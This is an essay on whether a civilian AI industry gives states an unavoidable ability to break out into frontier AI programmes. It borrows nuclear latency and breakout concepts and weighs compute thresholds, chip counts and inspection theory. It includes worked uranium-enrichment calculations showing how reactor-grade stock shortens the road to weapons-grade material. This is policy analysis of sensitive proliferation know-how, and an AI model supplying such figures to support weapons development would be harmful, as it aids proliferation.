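# Does a Civilian AI Industry Make Strategic AI Latency Unavoidable?

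## Latency, breakout time and the civilian route to a nuclear weapon

AI latency is the ability of a state without a frontier AI programme to start one quickly, using people, equipment and knowledge it already has. A frontier programme is an effort to build AI systems at least as capable as the best in existence. One kind of international limit on AI would have states renounce frontier programmes but keep their civilian AI industry, meaning the firms, workers, data centres and models that supply AI for commercial use. Critics object that this industry relies on the same skills, computing power and models that a frontier programme needs, so a state with a thriving AI economy could break its promise at short notice. On this view, no rule or inspection can remove the latency while the industry remains.

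The word "latency" and most of the related terms come from the study of nuclear weapons. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and analysts have spent about fifty years trying to estimate how close a country with such plants is to having a weapon. Their answers range from weeks to many years, partly because they have interpreted the question differently.

### Latency and hedging

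*Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), by the political scientist Sagan, defines nuclear latency as how quickly a country could build a bomb, starting from its present technology, once its government had decided to. Sagan distinguished this from what he called self-sufficiency, which is whether a state could eventually build a bomb without foreign help. A country with steel mills, chemical engineers and car factories may do well on self-sufficiency and still be many years from a weapon.

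He objected that earlier researchers had estimated latency from general signs of industrial strength, such as the production of nitric acid, cars or radios. One such data set, by Richard Stoll, classed 48 states as capable in 1992 but left out North Korea, which had already removed plutonium-bearing fuel from its Yongbyon reactor. A later one, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, gave Trinidad and Tobago a higher latency score in 2001 than North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. Both data sets tracked the common ingredients of a weapons programme but did not treat the scarce one, fissile material, as essential. Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing it the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

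Sagan's definition does not require a government to want the bomb. Analysts call it hedging when a government deliberately keeps the option open. Levite, in an early article, described hedging as a national strategy between pursuing weapons and giving them up. The boundary between hedging and latency has stayed blurred. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Levite and Dalton (2026) reserve "latency" for capability that builds up unintentionally, as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes. On a scale they describe as rough, latency is more than two years from a weapon, hedging is a deliberate and reversible option more than six months away, and a "threshold state" could have at least one explosive device within about three to six months of deciding to build one.

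Sagan's usage is easier to apply, because outsiders can count centrifuges but have to guess at motives. Levite and Dalton come close to conceding this when they compare proliferation to a mountain. On the lower slopes, an observer can't tell people out for a walk from people who mean to reach the summit. Latency is therefore best defined as the capacity to build a weapon, whatever the motive, and hedging as latency that a government maintains on purpose.

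Hedging can let a government satisfy both hawks and doves at home and trade its restraint for benefits. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and, by Levite and Dalton's account, gained civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of American protection. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* is more guarded, arguing that an unarmed state can gain security from its nuclear programme but faces many obstacles. One is the risk of attack. Iran enriched uranium far beyond any plausible civilian need without building a bomb, and Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and 2026.

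Hedging is also mostly legal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges states without nuclear weapons not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them, but it does not define manufacture. A state can therefore collect most of what it needs for a weapon and still comply. In 1977, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues warned in *Swords from Plowshares* of states "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it".

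### Breakout, open and covert

Breakout is the move from permitted activity to the forbidden capability. It is open if the state announces the move or makes no effort to hide it. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, describes an open breakout in which a state produces weapons material as fast as it can and does not conceal its intentions or actions. A state breaking out openly may use plants that inspectors already know about, or it may first leave the NPT, which requires ninety days' notice. According to a Washington Institute monograph, North Korea is the only NPT member to have broken out openly. In a covert breakout, the state hides the work, usually at a secret site. Levite and Dalton call this "sneak-out" and presume that it takes longer than open breakout, though they add that nobody could estimate the difference with much rigour.

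Breakout time is the time between the decision to build a capability and its completion. Other governments care more about the response window, the time they have to act between the start of a breakout and the point where acting no longer helps. In an open breakout, they can use almost all of this window. A covert breakout may take longer overall and still leave less time to respond, because other governments can't act until they discover it.

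Analysts usually count only part of breakout time, the time a state would need to produce one "significant quantity" of fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, sets this quantity at 25 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. Levite and Dalton explain that analysts focus on fissile material because it is the bottleneck and because outsiders can observe and quantify it better than the other requirements. A usable weapon also needs a working warhead design, a delivery vehicle and a military that can handle it.

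Estimates that try to cover the later steps vary widely. Wohlstetter's team thought that nine countries with access to fissile material, including Japan and West Germany, could each build a bomb within a year, and that countries with only a reactor would need about four years. In 2006, Robert Harney and colleagues broke a uranium bomb project into 196 tasks and concluded that a state that already had a prototype enrichment plant would still need about four years. Sagan criticised both teams for extrapolating from American experience, which assumes a competence that many new programmes lack. He also criticised Harney's team for assuming American standards of testing and reliability, which a hurried government might skip. He concluded that any general measure of nuclear latency is "likely to be a chimera". A breakout time is meaningful only for a given starting point, degree of urgency and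 end product.

### Japan, the standard case

Estimates of how long Japan would need to develop nuclear weapons depend on the kind of weapons assumed. Sagan reports that outside observers often put it at six months to a year, while an internal Japanese government study, made after North Korea's test, reportedly arrived at three to five years. The two figures are compatible because the Japanese officials were considering a deterrent against North Korea, including a new breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a warhead small enough to fit on a missile. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months.

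Japan's latency rests on plutonium. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium chemically from spent reactor fuel, and Japan has had the technology since the 1970s. Japan Today's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant* reports the government's civilian rationale, which is that recycling helps a resource-poor country meet its energy needs and reduces the volume and toxicity of its waste. But a reactor meant to reuse the plutonium failed, and the stock has stayed large. 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential* gives the latest totals from a Chinese arms-control official, who cites Japan's Atomic Energy Commission: 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tonnes in Japan and 34.5 tonnes abroad. At 8 kg a weapon, the domestic part alone would be enough for about 1,200 bombs. This slightly overstates the stock's military value, since plutonium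 from power reactors is harder to turn into a reliable weapon than plutonium made for that purpose.

Dai Huaicheng, who speaks for the arms-control association of China, a rival of Japan, says that Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae's cabinet wants to build up Japan's nuclear potential. Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option. Japan's declared policy, however, has changed, or at least become less firm. Since the 1960s Japan has professed three non-nuclear principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them, or allow them onto its territory. According to nuclear-news' *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (2026), Takaichi said in August that Japan "maintains" the principles, but she would not say whether the security documents due by the end of the year will repeat them. The immediate question is whether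 American nuclear-capable forces may enter Japan, and a Japanese bomb is a more distant one. Japan's neighbours watch the wording closely because Japan has the same plutonium whether or not it keeps the principles.

### How reactor fuel shortens the road

Uranium is a clearer example because physicists can calculate how much of the enrichment work for a bomb a civilian plant has already done. Natural uranium contains about 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and bomb designers want about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 molecules drift toward the wall. Each machine separates the isotopes only a little, so operators link machines into cascades, where the output of one stage feeds the next. The same machines can enrich uranium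 beyond 5%.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Suppose that a plant takes in a mass F of uranium (the feed) and turns out a mass P of enriched product and a mass W of depleted leftovers (the tails). Write N for the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream. Glaser gives the standard formula:

Work = P · V(N_P) + W · V(N_W) − F · V(N_F), where V(N) = (2N − 1) · ln(N / (1 − N))

V is a "value function", which physicists chose so that the work depends on the separation achieved and not on the particular material in the machine. The other two conditions are that total uranium in equals total uranium out, and that the same holds for uranium-235.

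Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3%, requires (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or 218.2 kg, of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, then adding the product and tails and subtracting the feed, gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 separative work units.

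Most of this work is done by the time the uranium reaches 4.5%, a normal grade for reactor fuel. Producing 1 kg at 90% takes 21.4 kg of uranium at 4.5%, and each of those kilograms takes 6.23 units to make from natural uranium. That comes to 133 units, or 69% of the total, which leaves 60 units to get from reactor fuel to bomb material. The table repeats the calculation for higher grades, always for 1 kg at 90% and with 0.3% tails.

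| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium needed at that grade | Work already done | Work remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.711% (natural) | 218.2 kg | 0 | 192.9 units |
| 4.5% (reactor fuel) | 21.4 kg | 133.1 units (69%) | 59.9 units |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174.5 units (90%) | 18.5 units |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188.4 units (98%) | 4.5 units |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 1 kg | 192.9 units (100%) | 0 |

Uranium enriched to 4.5% is much more than a twentieth of the way to 90% in terms of work, because the work depends largely on how much uranium-238 the plant has to remove. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4.5% there are about 21, and at 90% there is only one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. The 60% row also shows why Iran's stock alarmed inspectors so much, since almost all the work of reaching 90% has been done by that point.

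The exact share of the work done at low enrichment depends on assumptions about the tails. Glaser used a cascade design that Pakistan apparently drew up for Libya. Its first stage enriches natural uranium to 3.5%, with tails at 0.4%, and later stages take it to 20%, 60% and 90%. The first stage accounts for 68% of the work and about the same share of the machines, even though 3.5% is below the grade of much reactor fuel.

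The time this work takes depends on the size of the plant. A plant of about 2,000 early-model centrifuges performs roughly 5,000 units a year. Making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes some 4,800 units, or almost a year at that plant. Starting with uranium already enriched to 4.5% reduces this to about 1,500 units, or three and a half months.

These figures assume ideal cascades, so Glaser simulated what an operator could do with cascades built for reactor fuel. The operator could re-pipe them into a series that enriches to 90%, or use batch recycling, which keeps the piping and sends the product back through the same kind of cascade. Batch recycling is impractical from natural uranium, at 387 units per kilogram against 165, but from uranium at 3.5% it works about as well as re-piping. Two passes reach weapons grade, the cascades settle into each new pass within days,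 and 1,968 machines would make 105 to 110 kg a year, enough for one significant quantity in under three months. Batch recycling uses 90 kg of low-enriched uranium for each kilogram of product, where the re-piped plant would use 32. A state with a large stock of fuel may accept this waste, and Glaser advised keeping such stocks small.

Two thousand centrifuges is a very small plant by commercial standards. One large power reactor needs around 25 tonnes of fuel a year, and making that fuel takes about 120,000 units of enrichment work. On paper, a plant able to supply one such reactor could turn 4.5% enriched uranium into 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium in under five days. In practice, the pipework and settling time would limit the speed, and the state would still have to make the metal, the warhead and the other parts of the weapon. But a country that enriches fuel for even a modest reactor fleet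 acquires, without intending to, the ability to produce fissile material for a weapon quickly. Safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether permitted material goes to a forbidden purpose, exist largely because of this overlap between civilian and weapons enrichment.

### Strategic latency

Other technologies with military uses have no equivalent of the 25 kg threshold. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, use a broader term for them, strategic latency. Davis (2011), in *Strategic Latency and World Order*, describes it as a condition in which technologies that could give military or economic advantage remain untapped. The laboratory's Center for Global Security Research lists a first volume on the theme from 2014, which Davis produced with Michael Nacht and Ron Lehman. Davis and Nacht (2018) followed it with *Strategic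 Latency: Red, White, and Blue*. Lindsay, in *Thoughts on LLNL Strategic Latency Report*, writes that nuclear latency concerns the path from nuclear power to nuclear weapons, while the Livermore volume covers almost any scientific advance that could become a military advantage, including lasers and 3D printing. Participants at a 2014 workshop at the Wilson Center in Washington argued that nuclear latency is a special case of strategic latency, but they did not agree on whether it needed a precise definition.

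Nuclear latency has a known end product, a weapon, and a known scarce ingredient, fissile material, so analysts can roughly estimate breakout time in months from a country's stock of that material. Strategic latency is a broader term with no fixed end product, so it has no breakout time unless one specifies a capability.

Davis spends most of his article on why so much latent capability stays unused. Scores of countries operate nuclear reactors, but only nine have nuclear arsenals today. A tenth, South Africa, built six weapons in the 1980s and later dismantled them. The capability to make chemical and biological weapons is even more widespread, because the technology has so many civilian uses, yet few states have built them. Davis considers cost, doubtful military value, domestic politics and international norms as possible reasons for restraint, and he denies that access to the technology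 has been the main limit. His cases do not settle how much each reason mattered, and some technologies did not stay latent, since militaries adopted rockets, radar and computers almost at once. But the cases do show that a state that could break out will not necessarily do so.

### How developers make a frontier model

How long an AI breakout would take depends on what the state would be making. The most capable AI systems today are mostly large neural networks. A neural network is a fixed, fairly short recipe of multiplications and additions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Almost everything a model can do depends on its weights, and developers find good values for them in stages.

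Developers start by collecting huge amounts of text, computer code, images and other data, which they filter and strip of duplicates. In training, the model processes this data piece by piece and predicts what comes next. After each batch, software measures how wrong the predictions were and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange their corrections over very fast links. After a very large number of repetitions, the model has picked up the grammar, facts and a good deal of the reasoning it needs to predict well. At this point it continues a text fluently but is a poor assistant.

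Post-training improves the model further. Developers train it on examples of good answers and on pairs of replies in which people or other models have marked the better one. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks that software can check, such as mathematics or programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer can also use a shortcut called distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

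Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a customer. It does not change the model's weights. Each request takes little compute, but a popular service handles enormous numbers of them. Developers also run inference during reinforcement learning, because each attempt at a task requires running the model.

A model's weights are a set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model or continue its post-training without repeating the original training. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and such models are called open-weight models, while other developers guard theirs as trade secrets.

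Compute is the computing power that all of this consumes. Developers measure the work done in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, much as kilowatt-hours measure electricity use. People measure the capacity to do that work by counting chips, and because chips differ in speed, they convert the count to H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and it performs about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training.

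Together, the two measures give an estimate of how long a training run would take. Suppose that a run needs 10^26 operations, a round number chosen for illustration, and that chips average 40% of their rated speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Ten thousand H100s would then need about 290 days, and a hundred thousand would need 29. These times assume that the chips can work together on one job. The H100-equivalent doesn't measure a chip's memory or how fast it exchanges data with its neighbours. Some jobs that ten thousand chips can do in one building with fast links would be much harder for the same number spread over fifty sites.

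## The argument that a thriving AI economy always carries latency

A frontier programme needs the same kinds of people, chips and models as a company that sells AI products, only more of them. It is tempting to go straight from this overlap to the conclusion that AI latency is unavoidable, but four premises lie in between:

1. Commercial AI and a frontier programme use the same inputs.
2. A state with a thriving AI economy holds those inputs.
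3. It can redirect them fast enough to matter.
4. No safeguard removes this ability without removing the industry.

If all four are true, the latency is irreducible. The argument also assumes that the state can direct its firms, so that their engineers, chips and models count as its own.

The American government has shown that it has some of this power. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce ordered the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. But making a company stop providing a model is easier than making its researchers build a better one, and a government has much less power to do either with a foreign company.

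The premise about shared inputs is hard to dispute, partly because it doesn't specify quantities. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading frontier developers. This helps the argument, since a great deal of hardware is then in other uses. But by Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The premise that a thriving AI economy holds the inputs is therefore shakier. A "thriving" AI economy could be one that produces AI or one that only uses it, and a country can use AI widely while owning almost none of the inputs needed to make it.

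### What "unavoidable" could mean

Suppose a state accepts the best possible safeguards short of closing its AI industry. Let T be the shortest time in which it could still break out, and W the time other governments would need to notice and stop it. The claim that the state's latency is unavoidable could mean any of three things.

The weakest form of the argument is that latency cannot be zero, so T is always finite. This is almost certainly true but hardly matters, because a country with good universities and no AI industry could also build a frontier model eventually. This is the AI version of what Sagan called self-sufficiency.

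A stronger claim is that safeguards can't reduce latency enough to make T longer than W. If so, a state could finish its breakout before anyone could respond, and an agreement would offer its members little protection. Facts about the AI industry alone can't settle this claim, because W depends on how closely rivals watch and how quickly they are willing to act. A six-month breakout is a serious problem if governments need a year to respond, but a manageable one if they need two months.

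The remaining claim is that only giving up the industry can lengthen T. This could be true even if safeguards can keep T longer than W. For example, a very low cap on chips might lengthen breakout to several years but ruin the country's cloud companies. The claim could also be false while T remains too short. A rule that cost companies nothing might lengthen breakout from two months to four, which may still leave rivals with too little time.

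The argument also depends on what "the industry" means. A state with nuclear reactors can buy its fuel abroad instead of building an enrichment plant. It keeps its nuclear electricity but has a much longer breakout time than a state that enriches its own fuel. It has given up an industry only if "the industry" means enrichment rather than power generation. Similarly, a state might keep using AI commercially while accepting limits on developing large models.

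Engineers can't unlearn what they know, but this establishes only the weakest claim. To show that agreements are pointless, a critic has to estimate both T and W and show that T is shorter.

### Matching the frontier and passing it

T also depends on whether the state wants its frontier programme to match the best existing model or to pass it. A state trying to match it knows the goal is attainable and can use published research, open-weight models and the stronger model's outputs, but a state trying to pass it has no stronger model to copy.

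Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this difference into a simple model of a leading country and a follower. The follower's progress each month has two parts:

Progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, the flow of knowledge from leader to follower. Its monthly rate, δ, is about 0.106, so diffusion alone closes roughly a tenth of the gap each month. In Gan's example, the leader has stopped and the follower is six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. That contribution shrinks as the gap closes, and the follower takes twelve months to catch up. With δ set to zero and Gan's other numbers unchanged, catching up takes about 20 months. Once the follower has caught up, any further progress has to come from its own research.

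This example is not based on measurements of a real country. Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the diffusion rate to them. The example is useful for showing the mechanism, in which a follower gets a lot of help until it reaches the frontier and none after that.

The purpose of an agreement determines which target its members should worry about. If they want to preserve a military balance, a rival that matches their best model is already a problem. If they want to prevent systems more dangerous than any that exist, they should worry mostly about states passing the frontier. Gan's model reflects this by counting the danger from using an AI model at a given level of capability separately from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows.

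### The claim that AI work is inseparable

The premise that no safeguard can help usually rests on the idea that civilian and dangerous AI work are the same work. Dasdan (2025) makes a very strong version of this claim in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper that compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He describes the civilian and military sides of AI research as "completely inseparable" because the same models, training techniques and hardware serve both purposes. He rates nuclear technology as somewhat separable, because power stations use low-enriched uranium and weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. He concludes that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible". He cites no source for this part of the comparison, so it depends on his reasoning alone.

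Even if the facts are right, shared equipment is not enough to show that separation is impossible. Reactor fuel and bomb material come from the same centrifuges, but nuclear technology is "separable" in Dasdan's sense because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Dasdan would also need to show that AI has nothing comparable to measure.

One candidate is the amount of compute used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, uses this measure and would start monitoring at training runs of 10^22 operations, which sixteen H100s could complete in about a week at full rated speed. The run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example is ten thousand times larger. A company that trains a small model to sort insurance claims and a state that attempts a frontier model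 may use the same type of chip and similar software, but the state would need far more chips.

This line also differs from Dasdan's. He asks whether an outsider can tell civilian AI from military AI, which is very hard when an army and a bank can use the same model. A limit on frontier programmes applies to both civilian and military AI, so an inspector needs to know how large a training run is but not who will use the result.

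This separation has drawbacks in the draft treaty, however. The treaty states a preference for limiting training by the finished system's capabilities, but it uses compute because that is an available proxy. It would also restrict research into better algorithms and prohibit post-training above 10^23 operations on models that existed before the treaty. Companies post-train models all the time, so this rule would affect ordinary commercial work. Dasdan objects to compute limits on related grounds, because better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability. He cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose early 2025 model he credits with frontier-level reasoning at far lower training cost. This is a better argument than inseparability, but it shows only that a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Dasdan himself includes hardware tracking among the partial remedies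 he thinks most feasible, which is hard to reconcile with the word "impossible".

Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) is more careful. Writing from OpenAI, he says that data, algorithms and compute give states the "latent capacity" to produce large general-purpose models, a claim close to the premise about shared inputs. But he treats distinguishability, the ease with which other states can tell civilian from military uses of a technology, as a matter of degree. He takes the concept from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, and rates it as low for data, very low for algorithms and low to medium for compute.

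He divides the monitoring of compute into four tasks. Outsiders have to track the chips, find out whether they are working on large general-purpose models, tell training from inference, and decide whether the purpose is civilian or military. He thinks the last is a significant challenge because chips have so many uses. He is more hopeful about the earlier ones, since the largest training runs need exceptional amounts of power and cooling, which satellites and other sensors might detect. An agreement that limits the size of training runs could work without determining whether their purpose is civilian or military.

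Hickey's paper supports the claim of unavoidable latency more strongly when it discusses finished models. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training on a small specialised data set, costs far less than the original training, and a model's weights fit into relatively small files that are hard to detect when moved. A state can therefore cheaply and quietly change what an existing model does. This helps a state that wants to adapt or match an existing model much more than one that wants to surpass the frontier.

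### Advice to Europe to build latency

Europe is a useful test of the premise that a thriving AI economy holds the inputs needed for latency. It is rich, with good engineers and many companies that use AI. If that were enough, Europe would already have AI latency. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argue in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* that Europe needs to build it, with Japan's civilian nuclear industry as their model.

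They worry that Europe could lose access to foreign models in a crisis. They reject full independence as unaffordable, citing an estimate that a European technology stack would take $300 billion and a decade of investment. They also reject simply adopting AI as fast as possible, because that would leave Europe with no fallback. As a middle course, they recommend the capacity to produce a "good enough" model quickly, and list five elements of it.

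A flagship programme would distil and repeatedly adapt leading open-weight models in a permanent laboratory or public body. Governments would pay for specialised data sets and shared compute on European soil. They would give people experience of every stage of model-making, so that foreign suppliers weren't the only ones with that knowledge. Public bodies would buy some open-source AI and practise switching between suppliers. The participating governments would agree in advance what sort of disruption should trigger a rapid build-up, with something like NATO's mutual-defence clause for AI.

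Ward-Jackson and McBride would also require each country to have a national laboratory, a strong AI company or some equivalent to join, because they think the coalition would otherwise have "nothing behind it". They still expect the resulting model to fall short of the frontier. Reaching the frontier would cost far more. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, estimates that a joint effort by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Tom Reed's write-up of an interview with him.

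This is fairly good evidence that a market for AI products does not provide latency by itself. It is not conclusive, because Ward-Jackson and McBride are arguing for public spending and have reason to stress what Europe lacks. They also have in mind a supply crisis, in which Europe would act openly and for its own use, whereas a government determined to break a treaty might accept more cost and disruption.

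Their proposal is a harder problem for anyone who hopes safeguards can prevent latency. They stress that the investments would be useful in peacetime, because the same engineers would help European companies and the same data centres would do commercial work. In the terms Levite and Dalton use for nuclear programmes, this would be hedging. But from the outside it would look like ordinary industrial policy, and it would be hard to forbid in an agreement that allowed a civilian AI industry.

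### Four imaginary states

The phrase "thriving AI economy" covers very different countries, so the table describes four imaginary states as examples. The chip numbers are round assumptions, and the real countries are only the nearest in kind. For scale, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

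| State | AI economy | H100-equivalents | Share of 17.1 million | Nearest real country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer | Uses foreign models | 1,000 | 0.006% | Estonia |
| The host | Foreign companies own its data centres | 200,000 | 1.2% | Malaysia |
| The builder | Trains mid-sized models | 20,000 | 0.1% | France |
| The full-industry state | Has its own frontier developers | 1,000,000 | 5.8% | China |

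The buyer may use AI more intensively than any of the others. In 2025 the government of Estonia, which has no frontier developer of its own, arranged for secondary-school pupils to use ChatGPT, an American product. Its 1,000 H100s would take about three years to complete the training run of 10^26 operations at full rated speed, and about eight at the 40% assumed earlier. A foreign government can also interrupt the buyer's AI economy, as users in allied countries discovered when Anthropic withdrew its models. Woodward and Rogoyski think states like this can realistically control inference by running models on their own machines, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The buyer is a clear exception to the premise that a thriving AI economy holds the inputs.

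The host country has many chips on its territory but little control over them. In 2025, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described Malaysia as on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. Foreign customers matter as much there as foreign owners. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 was rented abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. That month, new American rules required a licence for most advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

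A host government could seize the data centres, but the owners would know at once, so the breakout would be open from the first day. The government might also lose its supply of replacement chips. It would still need people who can train a large model, and a data-centre business does not necessarily employ them.

The builder has a tenth of the host's chips, but it employs people who train models. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest the developer Mistral as the core of France's national capability. Singapore is another example, with a state-backed programme, SEA-LION, that continues the training of American and Chinese open-weight models. Neither country has much hardware by the leaders' standards. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%, and described France's role as marginal. The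 builder may still be closer to a frontier programme than the host, because it could buy or rent more chips, while the host would have to find a team of experienced researchers.

The full-industry state comes closest to satisfying the premises. China is the nearest real case, although it already has frontier developers and considerably more than a million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimated about 2.8 million by adding up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or rented, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 and describes this as roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about two million.

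ChinaTalk's other estimate, based on the work the chips do, also came to about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk assigned only about 128,000 of these, less than 5%, to a dedicated training cluster and about 431,000 to serving users. It assumed that about a fifth of the fleet was running at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online. A commercial economy with a million chips therefore has far fewer ready for a frontier training run, and the breakout time of the full-industry state depends on how many of the others its government could bring together.

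## Why uranium enrichment could be inspected, and whether AI can be

Dasdan's contrast between nuclear technology and AI is common but only partly right. An inspector can tell reactor fuel from bomb material, but only with a sample or an instrument inside the plant. From outside, a plant making one looks just like a plant making the other, and the same plant may make both at different times.

Before most countries had a reactor, American officials understood that a peaceful nuclear programme could bring a country close to a bomb. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes declassified papers on the subject. In 1955 Gerard Smith, who advised the Secretary of State on atomic energy, expected many countries to produce large amounts of fissile material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes". According to a 1957 intelligence estimate, a country with fairly large reactors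 and processing plants would need little further investment to start a weapons programme. A 1963 estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". By 1968 State Department planners had concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programmes would be the nearest to a bomb. These officials were describing latency, in much the same terms that critics now use about AI.

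The officials concluded that civilian nuclear power would have to be inspected, not that it was unacceptable. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the White House that inspectors at a centrifuge plant would need continuous access to the perimeter of the process buildings. They would also have to measure the electricity and uranium going in and the product and tails coming out. Those measurements would let them check that as much uranium came out as went in, both in total and for uranium-235 separately. Seaborg's list did not require inspectors to see the centrifuges, whose design was the plant's main secret.

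The NPT made a similar bargain three years later. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, admitted that nobody could write a comprehensive definition of the forbidden activities, so the treaty banned weapons and left enrichment and reprocessing legal under inspection. Inspection gave other governments a better idea of how much latency a country had, and some warning if the country began to use it, but did not remove that latency. Inspection also depended on the inspectors knowing where to look. Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until the early 1990s, and in 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency obtained wider rights of access through an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol.

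### Two properties of a technology

If enrichment is so hard to tell from bomb-making, it needs explaining why governments let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants when they have refused inspection of so much else. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation uses two properties. One is distinguishability, the concept that Hickey later borrowed for AI. They judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A battleship has armour and heavy guns that a cargo ship lacks, while a microbe grown for a vaccine may look the same as one grown for a weapon.
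- **Development.** The military and civilian versions may come from the same equipment and methods, or from different ones.
- **Deployment.** Armed forces may put the technology in different places or operate it differently, as when they bury missiles in silos.
- **Conversion speed.** The longer a conversion takes, the better the chance that somebody notices.

Enrichment does badly on all four. Low distinguishability makes violations hard to detect, so governments need much better information before they can trust that others are complying, and often only inspectors can get it.

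The other property is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to spread furthest. High integration creates a disclosure problem, since an inspector who comes to check one thing also sees others. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a treaty on armed drones, under which inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to check that they weren't building armed models. The inspectors would also learn a lot about the country's capacity to make military drones of every kind, and which factories to bomb in a war.

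Nuclear technology is different because it has few uses. It makes electricity, explosives and radioisotopes, mostly at isolated sites. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal secrets from Western nuclear industries, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that they feared inspections would compromise the rest of their defences. The government even saw an advantage in inspection, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

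The two properties combine into four cases. The numbers in the table are the cases that Vaynman and Volpe assigned to each.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 (2 cases) | Disclosure problem. Governments watch from a distance or restrict inspections. Warships, aircraft, artillery (16 cases) |
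| **Hard to distinguish** | Detection problem. Governments can accept intrusive inspection. Nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | Both problems at once, the "dead zone". Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 (5 cases) |

### The record of 24 weapon technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for weapons, since the industrial revolution. Their list has 24, and they graded each high or low on both properties using a written codebook and historical case studies. They also looked at whether governments had tried to limit each technology, what the governments agreed, and whether worries about detection or disclosure had influenced the talks. Some technologies changed grade over time, so the 24 became 29 cases.

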